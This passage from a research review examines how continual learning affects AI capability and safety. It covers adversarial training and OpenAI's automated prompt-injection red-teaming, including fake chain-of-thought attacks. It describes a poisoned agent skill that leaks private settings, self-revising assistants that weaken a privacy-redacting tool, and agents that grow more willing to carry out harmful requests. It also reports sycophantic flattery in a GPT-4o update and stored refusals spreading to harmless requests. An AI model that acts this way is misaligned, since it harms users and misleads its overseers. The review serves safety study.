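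Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same in both conditions, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost an average of 5.9 points in long sessions. All three models became less thorough and wrote 20% to 60% less text per task. This saved effort but also carried hidden mistakes into later tasks. For example, one agent wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, then reused it on later tasks. Runs that used scripts with fixed limits succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. The agents chose which scripts to write, so other differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap.

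On the software tasks, all three agents scored lower when they could keep up to 900,000 tokens of history than when a 200,000-token limit forced them to summarise older work. Summarising very frequently also hurt performance, because agents lost information they needed.

### Comparing equal amounts of experience

In July 2026, another group of researchers argued that the field had defined continual learning too narrowly, as managing context and avoiding forgetting. They thought it should mean becoming more competent as the world changes, both when a model enters new subjects and when facts in a familiar subject go out of date. They found that no method was best at everything. Revising a model's written instructions worked quickly on new material but hurt performance on later tasks. Training a model to imitate better answers built up knowledge steadily but was poor at replacing old facts.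 Reinforcement learning during use handled changed facts best, but it could go wrong when rewards were unreliable.

A model that never forgets but also never improves would not meet their definition. But their definition, like Jin and Lee's, doesn't separate the effect of change from the effect of practice. An experiment in the database domain could separate the two. One agent would answer 40 questions, with the database rearranged after the 20th, while another answered 40 questions about a database that never changed. Both would then answer new questions about the original database, to measure net gain, and about a second rearrangement that neither had seen, to measure carry-over. None of the agent studies discussed here made that comparison.

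Qin and colleagues came close in one experiment, in which every agent started each forecasting project afresh but could read cards containing an agent's summaries of earlier experiments. Some agents received cards from related projects and others from an unrelated series. For three of the four models, the related cards improved the first solution but slowed the search for better solutions. They did the reverse for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect on final scores was small for three models and negative for GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the apparent benefit of relevant memory may therefore come from having any research advice at all.

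For a closer comparison, Froger and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model in two ways. The control practised assistant tasks one at a time. The other version practised the same tasks in groups of six after a long history of earlier work, and was rewarded for how each task affected the later ones. Its average reward rose by 91% during training, compared with 3% for the control. They then tested both versions on the software problems, which neither had trained on. The control scored 21.9 points lower in long sessions than in fresh ones, while the other version scored only 6.0 points lower. In long sessions, the other version also scored higher than the control on all three sets of tasks.

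This is the best evidence of carry-over among these studies, because the ability to work in a long session transferred to a new subject and the control had practised the same tasks. The two versions were not matched exactly, since processing long histories takes extra computation, and the test used long sessions, which only one version had practised. The result shows that a model can learn to cope with accumulated history. To show a net gain, the same model would have to beat its control on tasks done one at a time, without any history.

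## Learning from attacks and failures

Froger and colleagues' agents met whatever difficulties their tasks contained, but a developer can also look for difficulties on purpose. In adversarial training, a person or a program finds inputs that make a model fail. The developer adds these inputs to the training data with the right answers, retrains the model, and the search starts again.

### Training on the worst case

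Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce its average loss L(θ, x, y) on inputs x with correct answers y. The standard form of adversarial training replaces this with

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where δ is a change to the input, S is the set of permitted changes and E is the average over the training data. For each picture, an algorithm first looks for the permitted change that causes the largest loss. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the average of those losses. S usually contains only changes too small to alter the right answer.

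Small changes to an input can do great damage if they all push the output the same way. Suppose a model adds up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by 0.1 or −0.1. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction moves the total by only about 0.1, because most of the changes cancel out, but choosing the most harmful direction for each pixel moves it by 10. Domain randomisation, which varies conditions at random, would almost never produce the second case.

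This training makes a model more robust to such changes but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, trained the image classifier EfficientNet-B3 only on pictures altered by up to 4 brightness levels per pixel. It classified 78.2% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 81.7% for the same network after ordinary training. They cite earlier studies with larger losses, of about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet. Some researchers argue that the loss is unavoidable because a robust classifier has to rely on different features, while others attribute it to a shortage of training data.

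### When altered pictures raised ordinary accuracy

Xie and colleagues suspected that the loss came partly from normalisation layers, which rescale each channel using its average and spread. If a channel averages 10 on ordinary pictures and 14 on altered ones, a network training on an equal mixture will use an average of about 12, which is wrong for both.

Their method, AdvProp, gives the network two sets of normalisation layers, one for ordinary pictures and one for altered pictures. Both kinds of picture share all the other parameters, so the network can still apply what it learns from altered pictures to ordinary ones. After training, the developer discards the layers for altered pictures. The table compares ordinary training with AdvProp for a larger network, EfficientNet-B7.

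| Test | Ordinary training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| Difficult natural photographs, accuracy | 37.7% | 44.7% |
| Pictures with their texture replaced, accuracy | 21.8% | 26.6% |
| Damaged pictures, error score (lower is better) | 59.4 | 52.9 |

The gains were much larger on the three shifted tests than on ImageNet. On ImageNet, networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 gained at most 0.4 points and larger ones at least 0.6. Some of the smallest gains may be due to selection, because the researchers tried several attack strengths and reported the best for each network.

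AdvProp also used about seven times as much computation per batch as ordinary training. A five-step search for harmful changes takes five passes through the network, and training takes one more on the ordinary pictures and one on the altered ones. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) found that limiting AdvProp to the computation used in ordinary training severely reduced its accuracy, and proposed simplifying the most demanding steps to keep the benefit with less computation. To show a net gain, the full version would have to beat a network given seven times the usual training on ordinary pictures.

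The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) lists other cases in which adversarial examples raised ordinary accuracy, including large models trained partly on unlabelled data and models that answer questions about pictures. But it describes adversarial training as generally lowering ordinary accuracy.

### Rounds of human-written examples

People can find failures that small pixel changes would never reveal. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to write sentences that would fool a language model. Given a short passage, the model had to decide whether each sentence was definitely true, definitely false, or neither. Other people checked the answers. The researchers then trained a new model on the collected examples and had people attack it, for three rounds in all.

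If training on earlier attacks helps against later ones, each round should be harder for the attackers.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3, all passages | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that caused a confirmed error | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Average seconds per confirmed error | 199 | 355 | 284 | 337 |

The second round was clearly harder than the first, but the researchers had switched from BERT to RoBERTa, a stronger model, and added another source of training data. They had also raised the limit on tries from 5 to 10, which by itself could increase the average number of tries. Rounds 2 and 3 are easier to compare because both used RoBERTa. On Wikipedia passages, the confirmed error rate fell from 8.1% to 6.9% between those rounds, which is at most a modest sign of carry-over.

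BERT learned a good deal from examples of the same round as the test but very little from earlier rounds. It got 28.8% of the round 3 test right before training on any of the attacks, 29.3% after training on round 1, and 33.4% after training on rounds 1 and 2, which is about what guessing would score. Training on round 3 examples as well raised the score to 46.1%. RoBERTa's results are less informative because the later tests consisted of sentences that had already fooled versions of RoBERTa.

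*Dynabench* (2021) turned this procedure into a public platform, whose creators hoped for a "virtuous cycle" in which error rates would fall quickly. The paper also describes an earlier reading comprehension project in which people took longer to write each valid hard question when the model was stronger. People also did worse at answering the questions written against stronger models, so longer writing times can mean that question writers have resorted to obscure questions.

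In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran a much better controlled test over 20 rounds. Three groups of workers each wrote 11,000 sentences about the same ten passages. The first group saw no model, the second tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. The researchers then trained a copy of the same starting model on each collection and tested each copy on about 1,000 sentences that specialists had written without trying to fool a model.

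Training on ordinary sentences gave the best results for the first four rounds. By round 20, training on attacks against the changing model gave 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary sentences, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. The attack dataset was slightly smaller after checking, so extra data can't explain the difference. The attacks produced a net gain, though they cost about twice as much per example to collect.

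The attack sentences were more varied and contained fewer giveaways. A model given only the sentence, without the passage, guessed the answer correctly 75.4% of the time in the ordinary collection and 69.7% in the collection from the changing model. The attacks did more than correct the quirks of one model, since a different, newer model also scored higher after training on them (85.8%) than after training on ordinary sentences (83.1%).

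Workers fooled the retrained model less often as the rounds went on, while their success against the fixed model stayed about the same. Retraining therefore made new attacks harder, but it is unclear how much of this effect came from the attacks, because the fixed model had no further training on the ten passages. On two existing datasets with other passages, none of the three collections made the model noticeably better than at the start.

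### Hardening models in use

Developers of language models now run this loop with automated attackers, and *PIPETTE* (2026) describes pairing such attacks with adversarial training as common practice in industry and research. The main target is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions that conflict with what the user or developer wants. The instructions can arrive directly in a chat message or indirectly in material the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using automated attacks to find weaknesses in a browser agent already in use, so that the company can patch them. This is close to the continuous stress testing that Jin and Lee recommend.

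The largest published example is OpenAI's GPT-Red, a language model trained to attack other models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it alongside a varied group of defending models. In each exercise on indirect prompt injection, GPT-Red could alter only a limited part of what the defender would read, such as one search result. It earned a reward if the defender broke the rules in the intended way. The defender earned a reward for ignoring the planted instructions and finishing the user's task. If defenders did not have to finish the task, they could do well by refusing to do anything.

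OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and some earlier models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. One test used new "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of these, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had not trained on the programme's attacks. OpenAI's project summary, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the company's hardest direct-injection test one-sixth as often as its best model from four months earlier. Ordinary abilities did not decline, whereas they did in most of the work on images.

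Indirect injections remained harder to resist than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks but 3.77% of its indirect ones. The next round of hardening reduced the indirect failure rate to 0.21%, based on the resistance rates in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

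Even a low failure rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would succeed at least once about 98% of the time at the old rate and 19% of the time at the new one. Both rates come from OpenAI's test environments, and the damage from a real attack also depends on what the agent has permission to do.

Each new model also differed from the last in size, data and other training, so the before-and-after figures don't isolate the effect of the attacks. A smaller experiment by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues comes closer to isolating it, by training defenders against attackers that kept learning and against attackers that stayed the same. On held-out direct injections, the defenders that faced learning attackers improved fastest and ended up the most robust. As with the human-written sentences, attacks were more useful when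 they were updated as the model changed.

### Attacks of a new kind

Critics often object that patching known failures leaves the next kind untouched. *Adversarial NLI* supports this objection, since BERT did no better than chance on a third round of attacks after training on the first two. Automated attackers can make the problem worse by repeating themselves. GPT-Red's developers found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, which a defender could learn to recognise without becoming safer in general. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses produced more varied attacks.

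Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested the objection by keeping several kinds of attack out of GPT-5.6's training. They trained it on the weaker half of a set of successful attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each area of use and every dataset for agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. During training, the share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose above 50% on every test and reached 89% on the highest. The researchers also found, after correcting one grading error, that GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a set that people had written for a 2025 competition.

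Hardening carried over to stronger attacks, new settings and human attackers. One plausible reason is that all these attacks exploit the same weakness. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with developers above users and both above anything in a tool's output. A model that has learned this ranking can reject a planted instruction whatever its wording. But GPT-5.6 was also a more capable model, and there was no version trained without the attacks for comparison, so we can't tell how much its greater capability contributed.

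The ranking is less useful against jailbreaks, in which the user asks for something harmful and tries to get around the model's refusal. GPT-Red had trained less on these. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, the new models resisted jailbreaks spread over several messages about as well as their recent predecessors. OpenAI considered these results provisional, but they fit the objection, because great progress on injections had not visibly improved resistance to a different kind of attack.

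GPT-6 Astra became more resistant to jailbreaks after OpenAI extended its training. In tests over several messages, it did better than earlier models against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training and describes as quite different from the ones it trained on. On a separate set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that refusals rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra. Such comparisons can exaggerate progress when the test prompts were chosen because they had worked on older models, as in the Astra system card's fixed jailbreak tests. Half of the prompts in those tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

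Together, these results contradict the strong objection that training on attacks only teaches a model to recognise the ones it has seen. A weaker objection remains, because the benefits have carried over most clearly between attacks that exploit the same weakness, and developers can only hold back attacks for testing if somebody has already thought of that kind.

### Switching between fixed defences

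Another approach is to prepare several defences and learn during use which one suits an unfamiliar attack. *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) applies this to drones that must avoid moving obstacles while an attacker falsifies their sensor readings. The paper presents a theorem that such a system is antifragile.

They first trained an ordinary flight policy and four robust ones. While each robust policy trained, an adversary controlled part of every action, with a share of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. The policies then stayed fixed. A selector scores each policy by

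r_k = d_min / d_k,

where d_k measures how far the attack shifts the rewards that policy k expects, and d_min is the smallest such shift. Shifts of 2, 4 and 8 would give scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The selector treats the score as a probability of success and keeps a running record for each policy. It then chooses by random draws that favour policies with good records. Older results count for less, so that the selector can change its mind when the attack changes.

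If p_k is the probability of choosing policy k and R_k is that policy's average reward under the current attack, the drone's expected reward is

Σ p_k R_k ≤ max R_k.

Suppose a drone has three policies that earn 40, 60 and 70 under an unfamiliar attack. A selector that starts by choosing equally among them earns about 57 on average. Once it picks the best policy 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, it earns 66. With more experience it can approach but not exceed 70, because the policies themselves don't improve. If the ordinary policy earns 90 without an attack, the rise from 57 towards 70 recovers part of the loss, but the drone is still worse off for having been attacked.

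Panda and Guo define antifragility as improving over time in response to stronger or unfamiliar attacks, so this example would qualify. But their theorem makes the stronger claim that the rate at which expected reward improves tends to a value above zero as time goes to infinity. A reward that kept growing at such a rate would eventually pass any limit, including the reward of the best policy. The theorem therefore can't hold as stated when the attack stays the same.

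The proof wrongly derives a minimum rate of improvement from a minimum reward. It shows that the reward stays above a certain floor. The argument is then that the floor rises, so the reward must rise too. But a reward above the floor can fall while the floor rises, just as someone's savings can fall from 900 to 800 while a guaranteed minimum rises from 100 to 200.

An earlier theorem in the paper, that the selector becomes certain to choose the best policy, has a similar problem. In the experiments, each result lost 20% of its weight at every step, so all the results in the selector's memory together carried at most the weight of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 new ones. With so little evidence, an unlucky run of results can make a worse policy look better at any time. The proof's upper bound on the probability of a wrong choice also does not shrink over time. A longer memory would make the selector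 more reliable under a constant attack but slower to react to a new one.

Both theorems also need conditions that change slowly or stay constant for long stretches. The paper uses a known regret bound proportional to √(K × M × T × log T) for K policies, M changes of attack and T steps. With 5 policies, 10,000 steps and 10 changes, the formula gives about 2,146, or 0.21 per step. With 1,000 changes, it gives 2.1 per step. If a policy can lose at most 1 per step, the second figure guarantees nothing. An attacker who changes tactics quickly enough can therefore keep the selector relying on outdated results.

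In simulated flights, the switching system earned about 50% more reward on average than other robust methods and had about 5% to 10% more flights without a conflict. It also did well when an attacker falsified the drone's position, a type of attack not used in training. Much of this may come from one good policy in the set. The policy trained with a 30% adversary had the smallest shift at most attack strengths, and replacing the selector with simpler rules did not significantly change total reward, although the original selector was safer.

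The method is also difficult to apply in practice. The selector calculates d_k by comparing a policy's expectations on true and falsified readings, but a drone under attack has only the falsified ones.

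## How continued learning affects safety and reliability

OpenAI's models got better at resisting planted instructions because their training rewarded resistance. Most systems that keep learning are rewarded for something else, such as finishing a task, matching a majority vote or pleasing a user. They can then become more or less safe as a side effect, and the score that guides their learning won't show the change.

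### Gains on one measure, losses on another

A training step changes a model's parameters in whatever direction reduces one measured error, L. Let S be an error that the training doesn't measure, such as how often the model obeys a dangerous request. A small step of size η changes S by about

−η × (∇L · ∇S),

where ∇L and ∇S list how strongly each error responds to each parameter. If the two errors respond alike, the product is positive and S falls along with L. If they respond in opposite ways, S rises. The update takes no account of which case applies. Catastrophic forgetting happens in the same way, but people usually notice it because they still test the old task.

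Continued learning can easily worsen a model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a medical model answers 100 questions with 70% confidence and gets 70 right. After an update, it gets 75 right, but with 95% confidence. If a hospital has a doctor check every answer below 80% confidence, the doctor would have checked all 100 answers before the update but would check none after it, so 25 mistakes would get through. Tent had a similar but milder effect on damaged pictures, raising accuracy slightly but more than doubling the calibration error.

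Worse performance on rare cases is also easy to miss because these cases hardly affect an average. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and should be refused. An update raises success on ordinary requests from 80% to 82% but cuts refusals of dangerous ones from 99% to 50%. The overall score still rises from 80.0% to 82.0%.

### Four routes to misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean harmful changes that arise while an agent improves itself. They studied changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the series of steps in which it calls the model). For three of these four kinds of change, they gave the agent or its model the same 160 requests for malicious programs before and after the change. The table shows the largest drop in refusals for each of the three.

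| Route | What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A model with 7 billion parameters trained on coding problems it had invented | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Memory | A coding agent received strategies from its earlier software repairs | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | A search program rearranged a coding agent's steps to raise its test score | 36.3% | 5.6% |

All four models that trained on their own coding problems became less safe. On a broader test with about 21,300 harmful prompts, their share of safe answers fell by 5.7 to 9.4 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. The decline was gradual in longer runs. But Shao and colleagues compared each model only with its starting version, not with a control that trained for as long on ordinary coding problems, so we can't tell whether the self-made problems caused the decline or whether any further training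 on code would have.

When the agent learned through memory, the model's weights stayed fixed. The agent worked on 50 software problems over three rounds and wrote down what had succeeded, and the researchers then put those notes in its prompt. Successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, a smaller change than the fall in refusals, so many of the programs the agent now agreed to write must have fallen short of what the attacker wanted. Some of the change probably came from the prompt's instruction to use the memories to complete the task. When the researchers told the agent to treat them as reference only, refusals recovered to 66.9%.

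Memory can also change an agent's behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, the agent's safety was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began offering refunds too readily, and its unsafe answers had risen sharply by round 60. The test had only ten questions, so the timing of the increase is more informative than its size.

Refusals fell because the search settled on a workflow that generates three answers and then combines or chooses among them, and the last step tended to favour detailed answers over cautious ones. If each answer had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the last step always chose a program over a refusal, the agent would refuse only when all three answers were refusals. That would happen 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. Answers to the same request aren't independent, so the close match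 may be partly luck, but a step that improves ordinary code can clearly remove refusals without anyone intending it.

The tool experiments are weaker evidence. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, an agent first wrote a tool to unpack an archive, then had to use it on an archive that might overwrite system files. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, and in 76% at worst. In a separate test, agents had to package public software that contained hidden malicious code, and even the best model refused only 7.3% of the time. Neither test has a baseline, and an agent that wrote fresh code for every task might have made the same mistakes. The results therefore show that agents are careless with tools, but not that learning made them more careless.

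### Harmful effects of harmless experience

An agent can become less safe even when it learns only from harmless tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, had agents built on seven language models collect lessons from ordinary tasks on websites or in a simulated household. The models' weights didn't change, but before each new task the agent retrieved and read a few relevant lessons. The researchers then measured how often the agents carried out harmful tasks. The table averages the results over the seven models, using lessons collected in advance.

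| Test | Harmful tasks | Carried out before | Carried out after | Range of increases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 100 | 47.1% | 59.0% | 6 to 14 |
| Other web tools | 657 | 48.8% | 52.2% | 1.8 to 6.7 |
| Household | 269 | 22.5% | 30.2% | 3.3 to 11.9 |

The rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and test. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to "execution bias", in which lessons from harmless tasks describe how to get things done but almost never when to stop. For example, a lesson about lighting a candle is useful for that task but unsafe to apply when someone asks the agent to start a fire. Retrieving more lessons at a time made the agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless.

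A longer prompt might also have weakened the effect of the models' safety training. To test this, the researchers removed the lessons and lengthened the general instructions by the same amount. Across five models on the browser test, the average rate was 41.2% without lessons, 53.4% with them and 42.6% with the longer instructions, so the content of the lessons mattered. Neutral text of the same length would have been a cleaner comparison, because the added text elaborated on instructions that included safety requirements and may have made the models slightly more careful.

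Part of the increase in unsafe behavior reflects greater competence. Annotators examined cases in which an agent had become unsafe and found that in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lessons had mainly taught the agent to write its plan in the right format. Those agents may have been just as likely to plan harmful actions before, but their plans had failed because they were badly formatted.

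In the longest run, an agent worked through more than 800 harmless tasks. The share of harmful tasks it carried out rose from about 52% to just over 55% and never returned to its starting level. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a decline in safety that doesn't correct itself. The lack of recovery is some evidence for that, but a 3-point rise on a test of 657 cases could easily be chance.

In a more realistic test, the agent's experience also included 50 harmful tasks. When the agent stored examples of carrying them out, it became more dangerous. Harmful behaviour rose much less when it stored examples of refusing them, whether or not it also stored examples of obeying. But stored refusals, like stored successes, influence every later task that resembles them, so the agent also began to refuse harmless requests and completed fewer ordinary tasks.

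*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with newer models. It gave pairs of personal assistants the same requests about an invented user's emails, finances and health. One assistant in each pair could revise its own instructions, memory procedures or tools, and the other could not. The assistants that revised themselves failed on safety in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%), compared with 833 of 3,435 (24.3%) for the unchanged ones. In one case, an assistant had rewritten a tool that removed private details by default so that it removed them only on request.

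The paper's most striking figures, 43.9% for the self-revising assistants and 0% for the others, come from 720 tests produced by a search for requests on which the self-revising assistant would fail and the unchanged one would stay safe. The larger count is more informative, but the search also shaped its prompts, so the gap may be smaller on everyday requests.

Such failures can occur without an attacker. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports agents that reused permissions wrongly despite being instructed to preserve authorisation. Whether a failure lasted depended on which version of the agent the selection step kept.

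### Amplification in test-time reinforcement learning

Test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for matching its own most common answer, can affect safety when the questions include harmful requests. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) trained five small models on competition mathematics mixed with harmful requests, using 60 harmful requests for every 100 mathematics problems. They repeated the experiment with three collections of harmful requests and tested each model on requests from the same collection that it hadn't trained on.

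Training often strengthened what a model already tended to do. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters initially gave harmful answers to 36% of the requests in one collection, and training cut this to 2%. On another collection, training raised the rate from 82% to 94%. The model is rewarded for the response that wins a vote among its own answers to a request, so training rewards refusing when most of those answers are refusals but can reward complying when most of them comply.

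Across the 15 combinations of model and collection, harmful answers became less common in 13, stayed level in one and increased in one. A smaller Qwen model went from 74% harmful answers to none, so the majority behaviour doesn't always grow. Khattar and colleagues point to how the method counts votes, which is by comparing the last words of each answer. Refusals tend to end with the same stock apology, while harmful answers end in many different ways. If 16 of 64 answers are refusals with identical endings and the other 48 comply with different endings, the apology wins the vote with a quarter of the answers. The method therefore amplifies the most common ending, which may not belong to the most common behaviour.

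After training on the mixture of mathematics and harmful requests, all 15 combinations were 1.5 to 14.0 points less accurate in mathematics than the same model trained on mathematics alone, even though they had extra training steps to make up for the time spent on harmful requests. The worst case was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 6.5% before training, 14.0% after training on mathematics alone, and 0% after training on the mixture. The models had started to reuse stock phrases for every problem. For example, one model often wrote that a problem was a classic and that the answer was 0.

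Adding harmless instructions instead of harmful requests made all five models 2 to 16 points more likely to answer harmful requests. Khattar and colleagues think rewarding a model for following instructions made it more compliant in general. This resembles the execution bias Zhao and colleagues found, but here the change was in the weights instead of the memory.

### Poisoned data

Data poisoning means adding examples to the data a model learns from to change its later behaviour. A malicious input can make a frozen model give a bad answer, but it doesn't change the model for the next user. If a shared model adapts to its inputs, one user's data can affect everyone else's answers. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) therefore measures the success of such attacks by the model's errors on other users' ordinary inputs.

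Pseudo-labels make the problem worse because the model has no independent source of correct answers. *ADAPT* (2025) presents a malware detector that learns from its own labels. The paper warns that poisoned files could reinforce the detector's wrong predictions, and calls defence against targeted poisoning an open problem. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026), a detector that kept retraining on new files missed more malware after altered malicious files labelled "benign" entered its data, but its performance stayed stable when the same kind of file was labelled correctly.

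Agents can store a poisoned example as a procedure. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save reusable instructions, called skills, after finishing tasks. For example, an agent might save a software project setup routine that also sends private settings to an outside address. If another user later asks for only the standard setup, the routine leaks their settings too. To isolate the effect of saved skills, the researchers erased everything else between tasks.

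They measured how often an agent did harm on harmless requests in a new session. Across two combinations of agent and learning method, the rate rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks in the agent's history to 35.3% after three. Six more malicious tasks raised it only to 41.3%. Agents without saved skills did almost no harm on these requests, so the 16.0% starting rate is strangely high, and the size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Over the first three malicious tasks, the agents' success rate on the harmless requests also rose, from 30.0% to 55.3%.

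### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Researchers call this tendency to please users "sycophancy". ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

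OpenAI's staff, not the model itself, trained and approved the new version, but part of the training signal came from ChatGPT users. The update added a reward based on the product's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

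A modest change in weighting can reverse what a model learns. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while users give them 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 20% of the reward, the honest answer gets 0.76 and the flattering one 0.74. At 30%, the honest answer gets 0.74 and the flattering one 0.76, so training favours flattery. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data, and described its diagnosis as an early assessment, so the feedback buttons may not have been the only cause of the flattery.

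Several checks missed the problem. Automated tests of the model's behaviour gave generally good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on harm from malicious users, and no test used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong. Much like the new reward, those results came from people's reactions to the model, so they were a poor check on that reward.

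The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, which reduced the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Where safety or calibration held up

Continued learning doesn't always make a model less safe. When Khattar and colleagues trained their models only on mathematics, the rate of harmful answers changed by no more than 6 points in 14 of 15 comparisons and fell by 30 points in the other. Mathematics problems contain little that would make a model more or less likely to follow harmful instructions.

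When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, harm in the new session fell from an average of 13.1% to 1.5%. The apparent conflict with Zhao and colleagues' results may come from the final requests, which were harmless in Mao and colleagues' study and harmful in Zhao and colleagues'. An agent that has learned only from harmless tasks may rarely do harm unprompted but still be easier to misuse.

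The learning method also makes a large difference. None of Mao and colleagues' four agents did any harm in the new session when they learned with SkillOpt, but all four did harm on at least 25% of the requests when they learned with EvoSkill.

Adaptation can also target safety directly, as OpenAI's training against prompt injection did. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes EchoSafe, which stores reflections on past cases and uses them to adjust its safety decisions to the context. The survey treats this as evidence that agents can use memory to adapt such decisions, but not as a general guarantee for agents with memory.

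Adaptation can also preserve calibration. GAIN corrects a frozen classifier's answers only when it predicts that the correction will help. On the damaged pictures that made Tent overconfident, GAIN raised accuracy much more than Tent did and left calibration almost unchanged.

### How large a safety test must be

Small tests can miss real damage or report damage that didn't happen. *Phantom Gains*, for instance, records an apparent 10-point drop in safety that turned out to be false. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers at a rate of p₁ before an update and p₂ afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

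n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts for each version, if the two versions receive separate random samples.

| Change in the rate of unsafe answers | Prompts needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 385 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |

By this standard, Zhao and colleagues' 100-task browser test could reliably detect only changes of about 20 points or more in a single model. Their conclusion depends on all seven models having got worse on all three tests. Confirming the 3-point rise in the 800-task run would take about 4,300 tasks per version.

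Giving both versions the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed, because the developer can ignore those on which the versions behave alike. If responses to 8% of prompts changed from safe to unsafe and responses to 5% changed the other way, about 1,100 prompts would be enough to detect that 3-point rise in unsafe responses.

If a model gives no unsafe answers to n random prompts, we can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. A model with no failures on 300 prompts could therefore still fail about once in every 100 requests. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

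Most of these studies used a language model to judge which answers were unsafe, and testing more prompts doesn't correct the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, a model that gives no unsafe answers will still appear to fail 5% of the time.

Testing one updated agent for longer cannot show what would happen if it learned from a different sequence of tasks. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that severe losses of ability were concentrated in a few learning runs, while average performance could still improve. If one run in ten goes badly wrong, a developer who tests a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. The developer would need to test 29 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

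## Deciding which updates to keep

A developer can't prevent every bad learning run, but can stop one from reaching users by treating each change as a proposal. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. A person or a program proposes an update, such as new weights, a rewritten prompt or a new set of stored lessons.
2. The developer tests it on the new data and on protected abilities, which are the ones that must not get much worse.
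3. The new version runs beside the old one on real inputs, while users still receive only the old version's answers.
4. A rule that the developer chose beforehand, called an acceptance gate, accepts or rejects the update.
5. The developer keeps everything needed to return to the old version.

### Average gains and per-ability limits

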